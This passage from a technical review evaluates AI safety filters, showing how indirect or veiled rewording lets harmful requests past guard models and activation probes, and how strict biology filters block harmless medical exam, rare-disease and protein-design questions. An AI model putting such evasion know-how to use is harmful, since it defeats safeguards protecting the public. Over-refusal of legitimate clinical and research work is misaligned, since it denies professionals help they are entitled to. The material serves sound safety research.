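The guards also missed more of the indirect requests that the model answered, which are the ones that matter most. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the indirect requests the model refused but only 4% of those it answered. The figures were 55% and 26% for Qwen3Guard, 63% and 47% for WildGuard, and 63% and 55% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The answered requests may have been milder, which could explain why both the model and the guards let them through. To check this, Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered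 ones in every category. Differences between categories, such as weapons and misinformation, therefore don't fully explain the gap, though requests within a category can still differ in severity.

Faulty labels may also explain low recall. Zaratiana and colleagues found that many of the Aegis 2.0 cases their own guard missed were short fragments such as "Are you doing well today?", which annotators had marked unsafe because of the conversation around them. In Karne's data, WildGuard caught 26% of the answered indirect requests from Aegis, against 64% from HarmBench and 52% from StrongREJECT. But every guard caught refused requests more often than answered ones in all three collections, so dubious Aegis labels cannot explain that difference.

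A second protected model, Qwen3-32B, gave similar results. It answered 482 of the indirect requests and 27 of the blunt ones. It refused 470 requests in their blunt form but answered them in their indirect form. Of these 470, the best guard let through 195 and the worst let through 422.

### Why AUROC stays high while recall falls

A short calculation shows how WildGuard can combine an AUROC of 0.96 on indirect requests with a recall of 54%. For each harmful request i, let qᵢ be the share of ordinary prompts that score below it. With M harmful requests, and leaving ties aside,

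AUROC = (1/M) Σᵢ qᵢ

recall at a 1% false positive rate = the share of requests with qᵢ ≥ 0.99

A request that outscores 95% of ordinary prompts adds 0.95 to the sum in the first formula, nearly the maximum of 1, but adds nothing to recall, which counts only requests that outscore 99%.

The 54% of indirect requests that WildGuard flagged have q between 0.99 and 1, so the remaining 46% must average about 0.92 for the overall average to be 0.96. On average, the missed requests therefore scored higher than about 92 of every 100 ordinary prompts, but a filter that may flag only one in 100 ordinary prompts still misses them.

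For Llama Guard 3, the same calculation gives the missed requests an average q of about 0.65, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Indirect wording worsened the model's ranking as well as lowering scores below the threshold, so moving the threshold helps much less than it would if only the scores had dropped.

### Filters that use the model's activations

A filter that uses the protected model's activations might avoid the problem, since the model evidently processes an indirect request well enough to answer it. Karne trained two activation probes on 3,000 labelled prompts. One uses the activations at the last token of the request, and the other learns how to weight the tokens. The third filter was Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts.

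| Filter | Flagged, indirect | Of those the model refused | Of those the model answered | AUROC, indirect | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 0.92 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 0.83 | 261 |

Overall, these filters flagged slightly more indirect requests than Qwen3Guard did. But a larger share of the requests they flagged were ones the model would have refused anyway, so they let through more of the 344.

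The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests defines a direction, and a request's position along it serves as a reading of how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. Karne expressed this reading in standard deviations of the ordinary prompts. Indirect requests that the model refused averaged +3.1, and those it answered averaged +1.2. The 1% threshold is +2.1, between the two. For the 344 requests, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the softer one that the model answered. When soft wording lowers the reading, the model tends to answer and a filter built on the reading tends not to flag the request, so the two fail on the same requests.

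This runs against the idea behind Latent Guard, the filter introduced in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). The paper argues that a model may still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse it, so a filter can use that representation to catch the failure. In tests on Llama 2, Latent Guard recognised 93.9% of the plain harmful requests that the model had accepted, against 45.5% for Llama Guard 3. It recognised only 41.6% of the requests that had got past the model through persuasive wording, though Llama Guard 3 recognised none. These results already suggested that wording could lower the internal reading of harmfulness too.

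*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a preprint from October 2026, tested the idea more rigorously by rewording harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The median model refused 32% of the reworded harmful prompts and 4.5% of the reworded harmless ones. With its threshold set to give the same false positive rate as the model's refusals, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts. It did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 models and better in none. Its median AUROC was 0.62, below the 0.75 of a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Training it on 20 times as much data raised its AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.65.

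The same preprint compared the filters on harmful and harmless requests written in the same kind of disguise. Each filter's score was the share of harmful requests it passed plus the share of harmless ones it flagged, so a perfect filter would score 0 and random guessing would score 1.0. Latent Guard scored from 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50.

The two preprints reach opposite results about which filter is better. In Karne's test, Latent Guard beat Llama Guard 3 on the 344 requests at every threshold. Llama Guard 3 had the higher AUROC in every model on the reworded prompts of October's preprint. The prompts and models differ, but the choice of harmless texts may well explain the reversal. Karne compared reworded harmful requests with ordinary prompts in their original wording. A filter can do well on that comparison by detecting differences in subject,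 since ordinary traffic contains few questions about weapons or fraud. The task is harder when the harmless texts have been reworded in the same way.

### Looser thresholds

Lowering the threshold lets an operator catch more harmful content but also produces more false positives. The table shows how many of the 344 requests each filter let through at four settings.

| Filter | 0.1% false positives | 1% | 5% | 10% |
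|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 80 | 39 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 103 | 85 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 259 | 130 | 93 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 160 | 107 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 108 | 108 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 199 | 170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 294 | 272 |

The last two figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are for false positive rates of 4.0% and 7.2%, the closest available to 5% and 10% because its scores are bunched together. Its figure of 162 at the 1% setting also differs slightly from the 153 in the earlier table.

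Karne correctly stresses that every filter caught refused indirect requests more often than answered ones at every setting, but this understates how much a looser threshold helps some filters. WildGuard let through 177 of the 344 requests when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, and only 39 when it was set to flag 10%, as one would expect if the requests it missed lay just below the threshold. Llama Guard 3 still let through 272 at the 10% setting.

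The 1% figure holds only for the traffic on which the operator measured it. When Karne applied the same thresholds to LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, the filters flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the harmless prompts. Returning to 1% required stricter thresholds, at which WildGuard let through 258 of the 344 requests and Qwen3Guard let through 330. Both collections consist of general conversation, so a hospital's traffic would probably need a different threshold, and neither collection shows what recall would be at that threshold.

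### Two filters instead of one

Operators often run several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If a system blocks any request that either of two filters flags, the best pair is WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. With each at its own 1% threshold, they let through 108 of the 344, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But together they also wrongly flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, because their false positives don't fully overlap. With its threshold loosened to that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116, so most of the pair's apparent gain came from the extra false positives.

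For a fair comparison, Karne tightened both thresholds until the two filters together flagged 1%. The pair then let through 163 requests, more than the best single filter. If the two filters had missed requests independently, the pair would have let through about 149. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent, and a stack of all seven filters let through 184.

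Averaging the two filters' rankings worked better for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, reducing the number to 133, but it didn't beat the best single filter for any other pair. A second filter helps when it makes mistakes for different reasons, but all seven of these filters respond to the same change of wording, whether they use text or activations.

### Steering a guard toward blunt wording

The comparisons so far show that verdicts change with explicitness. To test whether the guard itself uses explicitness as a cue, Karne changed the activations inside Qwen3Guard while leaving the text alone. The experiment began with half of the requests. For each one, Karne subtracted the guard's activations on the indirect version from those on the blunt version, and then averaged the differences. The result is a direction e, scaled to length 1, and an average distance s. For the indirect requests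 in the other half that the model had answered, every activation h in eight of the guard's layers then became

h′ = h + α · s · e

With α = 1, the activations move as much as they do on average when a request's wording changes from indirect to blunt. The table gives the share of these requests that the guard flagged.

| α | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm component removed | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
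|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

A push of the same size in a random direction has almost no effect. In the third column, Karne removed the part of the explicitness direction that overlapped with the guard's own harm direction, and a full step still raised the share flagged from 26% to 85%. The fourth column gives the strongest evidence, because its direction was computed from indirect and blunt versions of 450 harmless prompts and so could not have picked up harm. Pushing along that direction made the guard flag nearly every request.

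The result suggests that Qwen3Guard treats directness as evidence of harm. A guard could learn this in training if most of the harmful examples are direct, as the linear classifier in the three-axis example did. Karne presents the result as consistent with this explanation, not as proof of it. The experiment covers only one guard, and the subtraction may have left information about harm in other directions. The experiment also pushed only harmful requests toward directness, so it doesn't show whether directness can make the guard flag harmless requests or only strengthens its response to harmful ones.

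Results on harmless text give a little support to the idea that guards treat directness as evidence of harm. On 2,000 harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard's false positive rate fell from 1.4% in the original wording to 0.6% in indirect wording, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. Both rates were already so low that the drop means little in practice. The cue is also more than a list of alarming words, since at their 1% thresholds the four guards flagged between 0% and 4% of XSTest's safe prompts, which are full of words like "kill".

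Karne then retrained two guards on requests at all three levels, which sharply raised recall on indirect requests but caused some new false positives. All of these results come from single English requests without earlier conversation, and most involve one protected model. The indirect versions are also longer than the direct ones, with a median of 46 tokens against 20, so the requests differed in length as well as explicitness.

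### Other guards and other prompts

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found a similar effect with a different design in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They tested 13 dedicated guard models and two versions of Mistral, a general model, with instructions to moderate. For their harmful texts, they took 100 plainly dangerous prompts from a public test suite and wrote a veiled version of each by hand, because they had found that automatic rewriting often changes the meaning.

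On average, the 15 models missed 7% of harmful prompts in the original wording and 30% in the veiled wording. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard at the time, went from 1% to 32%. The same guard missed 85% of indirect requests in Karne's test. Bassani and Sanchez used more obviously dangerous prompts and did not hold the guards to a common false positive rate, and either difference could explain the gap.

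IBM's four Granite Guardian models did best, missing between 3% and 9% of the veiled prompts. Kang and colleagues also found this family strong on formal language. But Granite's high recall may come partly from a tendency to flag whatever departs from standard English. Bassani and Sanchez also misspelled keywords in 100 safe prompts. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged between 40% and 62% of the misspelled prompts and the other three Granite models between 7% and 27%, although all four had flagged at most 3% of the originals. None of the other 11 models flagged more than 3% of the misspelled prompts. Bassani and Sanchez did not test veiled versions of the safe prompts, so their results cannot show whether the same tendency explains Granite's low miss rate on veiled harmful prompts.

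*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested whether guards perform as well on unfamiliar prompts as on published ones. It ran ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of them set in professional or research contexts. The first two columns of figures give the share of prompts that each guard classified correctly, and the last gives that share for all harmless prompts.

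| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Young recommends judging guards by how little their performance drops on new prompts. Nearly all of those prompts are labelled harmful, so a guard that flags a lot of prompts will show only a small drop whether or not it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The measure would favour the guards in the last two rows, which both wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts.

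The drop in Young's study is hard to attribute to wording. Karne and the two Joint Research Centre researchers each compared a request with a reworded version of it, but Young's new prompts are different requests from the public ones, so they differ in subject and severity as well as style. The guards may also have seen the public prompts in training. Young raises this possibility but cannot confirm it.

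The labels are a further problem, especially for educational language. Guards let through 74% of the prompts with a research framing and 88% of a small group of borderline cases. The borderline cases include a question about which household chemicals one should never mix and a toxicology student's question about the symptoms of poisoning. The study appears to count letting these through as an error, though many teachers would want them let through. Some of the research-framed prompts ask how an organisation would detect and counter an attack. The harmless prompts listed by source also add up to 610, but the stated total is 510. The study is reasonable evidence that scores on public collections overstate how well guards do elsewhere, but it gives no usable estimate of how well they recognise harm in academic language.

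*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards checking a model's answers are sensitive to phrasing, as input guards are.

### Explicitness and register

Clinical wording can be explicit, as when a surgeon asks how to amputate a gangrenous toe. Evidence about how a guard handles indirect wording therefore doesn't show how it handles clinical wording. The veiled prompts of Bassani and Sanchez also differ from their originals in explicitness, so they don't isolate the effect of clinical wording.

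In Karne's results, the four guards flagged between 74% and 89% of direct requests, which name their aim in neutral language. This suggests that if clinical wording changed only the tone, guards would catch most harmful clinical requests that state their aim and miss many that leave it to be inferred. But the direct requests use ordinary vocabulary, and specialist terms might themselves lower a guard's score, or raise it if the guard associates them with dangerous subjects.

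Karne tested the retrained guards on outside benchmarks that include a class of harmful requests rewritten in technical terms, but the preprint doesn't report recall for that class. It gives average recall over all 24 benchmarks, which was 44% for Qwen3Guard before retraining, and separate figures for persuasive and adversarial prompts. A figure for the technical rewrites would still cover only harmful text. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) and *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) show that changes of style or of medical framing can weaken safety behaviour, but both measured models' own refusals, not filters' verdicts.

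A limited literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that changes only register and measures both how often a filter misses harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones. Such an experiment would need harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects, each written in plain and in technical wording that is equally explicit. Specialists would have to confirm that the plain and technical versions ask for exactly the same thing, since a more precise term can turn a general question into a detailed one. The filter's threshold would have to stay the same for all four groups. If recall fell from plain to technical wording while the false positive rate rose, technical wording would be making the filter worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If both rates rose or fell together, much of the change could come from the filter flagging technical text more or less readily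 overall.

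## How often harmless clinical and technical text is blocked

Most of the false positive rates given so far come from everyday conversations, which contain little professional writing. Several 2026 studies tested systems on medical and biological text and found refusal rates on harmless questions ranging from almost zero to 99%. Most of these studies tested whole systems, and only some distinguish blocks by the filter from refusals by the model.

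### Choosing harmless prompts

Almost everyone would agree that XSTest's safe prompts are harmless, so a system that refuses one has almost certainly reacted to its wording. But the prompts are short everyday questions, and a system that accepts them may still wrongly refuse a toxicologist's question.

OR-Bench is a much larger test of the same kind. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 80,000 prompts in ten categories that models often reject. Across 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless prompts. OR-Bench's size allows comparisons between subjects but makes it impractical for specialists to check every prompt. A harmless prompt about drugs may also not resemble anything a pharmacist would write.

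Tests in a specialist field use wording closer to professional language, but it is harder to show that their prompts are harmless. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test on controlled substances in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. The 73% is an error rate only if every question should have been answered. Medical examination questions avoid this problem because they cover material that students have to learn.

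### Medical examinations and rare diseases

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 on eight sets of biomedical questions in July 2026, before Anthropic narrowed the filter. They sent each question once through Anthropic's API, without a system prompt, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Collection | Task | Questions | Refused |
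|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Answer questions about tissue images | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Answer a question from a research abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing examination | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board examinations | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
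| VQA-RAD | Answer questions about radiology images | 179 | 0% |
| SLAKE | Answer questions about radiology images | 250 | 0% |

The zeros follow from the study's total, because the other six collections account for all 1,945 refusals. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the text collections. Difficulty does not explain the refusals on the licensing examination. Fable 5 did not correctly answer 258 of the examination's questions, mostly because it refused, but the other three models all answered 215 of those 258 correctly.

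Fable 5 refused mainly basic science questions. Step 1 of the licensing examination, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, accounted for 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. Clinical language alone therefore did not trigger most of the refusals, nor did it prevent them. Many of the refused image questions described a patient but asked about a mechanism, such as how a drug acts on a receptor.

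RareBench is an exception to this pattern. Its questions list a patient's symptoms and ask for the ten most likely diagnoses, which is ordinary clinical work, yet Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122. The original prompt described the model as a decision support system for a specialist physician. Okonkwo and colleagues removed that role and sent the 1,115 refused cases again, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them, so the role explains few of the refusals. It may explain even fewer than the 104 cases that were newly answered, because Fable 5 might have answered some of them on a second try with the original prompt, which the researchers did not test.

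The refusal rate varied with the source of the cases. It was 99.7% in a source made up largely of severe metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, and 48.8% in one where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but across all four sources the rates correspond to 1,011 refusals, which is the total for the second prompt. Even among three cases of Marfan syndrome from the same source, Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

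Okonkwo and colleagues say they ruled out several other explanations, but their tests were weak. For example, they compared cases that mentioned early death with cases that did not, and found refusal rates of 100% and 98.6%. Such comparisons can reveal little about the cause when a system refuses nearly everything. One untested possibility is that descriptions of metabolic disease often name abnormal levels of chemicals in blood or urine, which a filter might take for biochemistry.

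### Whether the filter or the model refused

Anthropic's launch documents described a filter for dual-use biology content that malicious actors could use, such as predictions of how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Okonkwo and colleagues point out that routine diagnosis and examination questions look nothing like this. They conclude that either the filter applied far beyond its stated scope or an undocumented safeguard was responsible, and that an outside test cannot show which.

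They also found no sign of the fallback to an older model. The API named Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals. The fallback may not have been turned on. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically after a flag, but the API returned a refusal unless the developer had turned the fallback on.

Other details suggest that the filter was responsible. Every RareBench refusal had a refusal code and no text, as expected if an input filter had stopped the request. On the specialist text questions, 266 of the 305 refusals were empty and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, which fits an output filter that stops an answer partway. Anthropic later said it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which also suggests the filter was responsible but does not explain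 why most of the Step 1 questions got through.

The study contrasts its refusal rates with Anthropic's claim at launch, also reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the filters left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. Both can be true, because if 4% of sessions included a biology question and the filter blocked every one, 96% of sessions would still be unaffected. The average is reassuring for a typical user, but a biologist can infer almost nothing from it about how often their own questions would be blocked.

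Anthropic has since explained that the filter deliberately blocks some content that is very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The August update moved the boundary so that the filter blocks less of this content. The company says the filter also became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. But it doesn't report recall for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop in blocks came from this improvement and how much from the looser boundary.

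Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions with the new release. This is the same figure as for the August change, so it may describe that change again rather than a further reduction. Either way, the rates in the table are for the launch filter. The 85% is an average over Anthropic's own products, so it doesn't show how many rare-disease questions the current filter would block.

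### The same task with a different protein

Examination questions can reveal false positives, but not whether a system refuses only the more dangerous requests. RefusalBench tests this with 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group applies the same kind of protein-design task to three proteins. The harmless version concerns a human protein. The borderline version concerns a protein from a pathogen that requires a high-security laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list. The dual-use version concerns a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models.

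A separate set of 15 prompts contains open requests for harmful help, with no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows the refusal rates for seven of the models. J (Youden's J) is the refusal rate on dual-use proteins minus the rate on human proteins. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for a system that refuses both equally often.

| Model | Human proteins | Dual-use proteins | All 141 prompts | J | Openly harmful prompts |
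|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

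A model's overall refusal rate doesn't measure how well it distinguishes human proteins from dual-use ones. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate of the 19 models but barely distinguished the two, while Grok 4.20 separated them best and ranked seventh. The overall rate also obscures what changed between model versions. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them about human proteins, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the added refusals blocked no more of them.

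J has a weakness too, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts keep a legitimate research context. The published example asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step toward a treatment. If the calculation uses the openly harmful prompts instead of the dual-use ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92 and Grok's from 0.79 to 0.97, while Opus 4.5's stays at 0.67. Gemini's score therefore depends heavily on whether refusing to help with toxin research counts as a success or an error. The alternative score is only a rough check, since there are just 15 openly harmful prompts and their wording doesn't match that of the human-protein prompts.

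The dual-use example also calls its target a toxin and a "select agent", the US legal term for a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. A filter could score well on such prompts by recognising these terms, without analysing the biology.

Refusals also depended on the type of task, so pathogen names alone do not explain them. For human proteins, the four Anthropic models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. For borderline proteins, they refused 35% of requests for data-analysis scripts and every request in the other seven categories.

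Weidener and colleagues attribute these refusals to Anthropic's deployed service, which combines a filter and a model, rather than to the model alone. On the openly harmful prompts, all of Anthropic's refusals were filter blocks. On the main set, 99.8% of its refusals carried the same reason code, which the researchers take as a sign of a filter with a few fixed responses. However, the researchers automatically assigned that code to filtered responses, which partly explains the uniformity.

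### A hazard in an attached file

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) separated filter blocks from model refusals using the distinctive codes and messages that providers return. It tested AI agents, which can open files and run software, on 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. Of these, 61 are routine tasks that come from published research and often contain alarming terms. One, for example, resembles antivenom research and names the toxin to be neutralised. The other 46 read like ordinary laboratory work but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file such as a protein sequence.

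Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on those with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on the surface wording of a request, so a filter may block a task with alarming terms and miss a hazard in a data file. The study's design made part of this result likely, because the specialists kept obvious warning terms out of the hazardous tasks. The results therefore show that filters can fail this way, but not how often they do with real users.

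The paper also cites a correlation of 0.91 between refusal rates on the two sets as evidence that surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. This evidence is weaker, because providers that are stricter about biology would refuse more tasks of both kinds whatever cue their filters use.

In another version of the test, the agents had to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20% in one configuration. Asking the model to look for risks may have made it more suspicious in general without improving its judgement much. Few tasks remained for this comparison because the filters had blocked so many.

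It is debatable whether all the routine tasks are harmless. Wintermute and colleagues present them as a measure of strictness and expect developers to set different limits. A system that refuses them is stricter than the journals that published the work. That may be a deliberate choice for a public chatbot, but it would make the system a poor research assistant.

### Questions close to the boundary

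In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 questions, each of which had to pass three rounds of review. The specialists agreed that general users should get no answer to 398 of them and that everyone should get an answer to the other 144. The 144 acceptable questions include some on basic facts about virology, laboratory safety and biological weapons, to test whether systems can recognise harmless material close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

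Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the acceptable questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the questions they refused were mostly near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. These two models also refused more than 95% of the questions they were supposed to refuse. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of those questions, so its willingness to answer harmless ones is weak evidence that it can tell the two kinds apart.

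Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of acceptable questions it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. The provider's filter accounted for none of the refusals in May and almost all of them in July. A filter can therefore add a lot of protection with few new false positives, at least on these questions.

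The acceptable questions, however, are generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a filter could separate many of them by passing short general questions and blocking long practical ones. But scientists also write long practical questions, and some of the questions that systems should refuse under BioTIER concern legitimate research. Its specialists would let verified scientists get answers to 149 of the 398, but the test counts refusing any of them as correct.

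These differences between tests strongly affect the results. GPT-5.5 refused about 2% or less of BioTIER's acceptable questions, 44% of the routine research tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* and 57.9% of the human-protein prompts in *RefusalBench*. Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% of the same BioTIER questions and 76.6% of the *RefusalBench* prompts. A hospital or laboratory can't use any of these figures as its expected error rate, because its own questions may resemble one test much more than another.

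Differences in method may also affect the results. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in *RefusalBench*, including all the openly harmful prompts, but fewer than 30% of the dangerous questions in BioTIER. A gap that large may reflect how the researchers accessed the model or scored its responses, so its top *RefusalBench* ranking needs confirmation. Results also go out of date quickly. Between May and July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate for dangerous questions in BioTIER fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12.

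### When false positives are worth accepting

A simple calculation shows why a provider might accept many false positives. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the expected loss if the system answers a harmful request, r the share of that loss that a block would prevent, and B the cost of blocking a harmless request. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p · r · L > (1 − p) · B,  that is, when  p > B / (B + rL)

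If L is a million times B and a block prevents the whole loss, the provider should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. This policy would be right even if almost every request it blocked were harmless. If a block prevents only 1% of the loss, the cut-off rises to about one in 10,000. Disagreements about strict filters are largely about L, r and B, and no one has measured any of them well.

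Anthropic's case for strictness depends on L being very large. It judged that Mythos 5, which it released together with Fable 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, though it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. It adds that without a very broad filter, it would have had to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

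There is also some evidence that qualified people can make harmful requests. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If the company's account is right, professional language does not guarantee a harmless purpose.

The value of r depends on what else an attacker can use. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 questions that BioTIER labels as ones to refuse, so someone blocked by one provider can often get an answer from another. But BioTIER did not check whether the answers were correct or useful. Blocking matters most when the strongest models can give help that others cannot, as Anthropic says Fable 5 can. The case for blocking is much weaker for a licensing-examination question that three other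 models answer correctly.

The harm from a wrong block, B, also depends on the setting. Without a working fallback, the doctor gets no answer, but when Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, the doctor loses only the difference in quality between the two models. Opus 4.8 included the right disease among its ten suggestions in 56.8% of the RareBench cases. Fable 5's refusals prevent a fair estimate of how much better it would have done.

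Wrongful blocks disrupt automated research more, because one refusal can stop a whole sequence of tasks. If a filter wrongly blocked 5% of steps, each independently, about 40% of ten-step projects would be blocked at least once. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of protein-design agents in which three of six models refused every task.

Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The restricted field includes work with obvious medical value. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes work on early drug development and notes that the company's most capable model currently blocks life-science research tasks.

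Strict filters can also drive users to other providers. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If they move to a service with weaker safeguards, the strict filter inconveniences them without making their requests any safer. None of these studies measures how often wrong blocks delay diagnoses or cause researchers to abandon their work, so the size of B remains largely a guess.

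## Training a guard to disregard wording

Moving a guard's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A guard that ranked harmful texts above harmless ones regardless of wording would make fewer errors of both kinds, and several recent studies have tried to train one.

### How a style becomes evidence

Shortcut learning is reliance on a feature that only happens to accompany a label in the training data, as the classifier in the three-axis example relied on blunt wording. In a training set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the odds that a text in style s is harmful are

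P(harmful | s) / P(harmless | s) = P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 harmful training texts use clinical language, but only 30 of 1,000 harmless ones do. A clinical text in this set is ten times as likely to be harmful as harmless, so a guard that learns this pattern will be more likely to flag a pharmacist's harmless writing. If the numbers were reversed, it would be more likely to miss harmful content in clinical language. When a style appears under only one label, the training set has no counterexamples to correct the guard's reliance on that style.

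Guards that check answers can learn shortcuts too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a guard treats the wording of a refusal as a sign that the answer is safe. Such a guard could miss an answer that first declines and then helps anyway.

The usual remedy is counterfactual data, in which each style appears under both labels so that the ratio above is close to 1. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose developers wrote harmful and harmless prompts in pairs that share a topic and the same alarming words. They claim that this removes the keyword shortcut everywhere. Even if it does, balancing the vocabulary doesn't balance register or directness unless the pairs vary those too. The training data also include about 21,000 records listed under XSTest, which has only 450 prompts, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence that this guard can handle new text.

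In real traffic, clinical wording is probably a sign of an ordinary purpose, and balancing removes that signal from the guard's decisions. This trade-off makes sense where people with harmful aims can easily copy the wording.

### Training on paraphrases without labels

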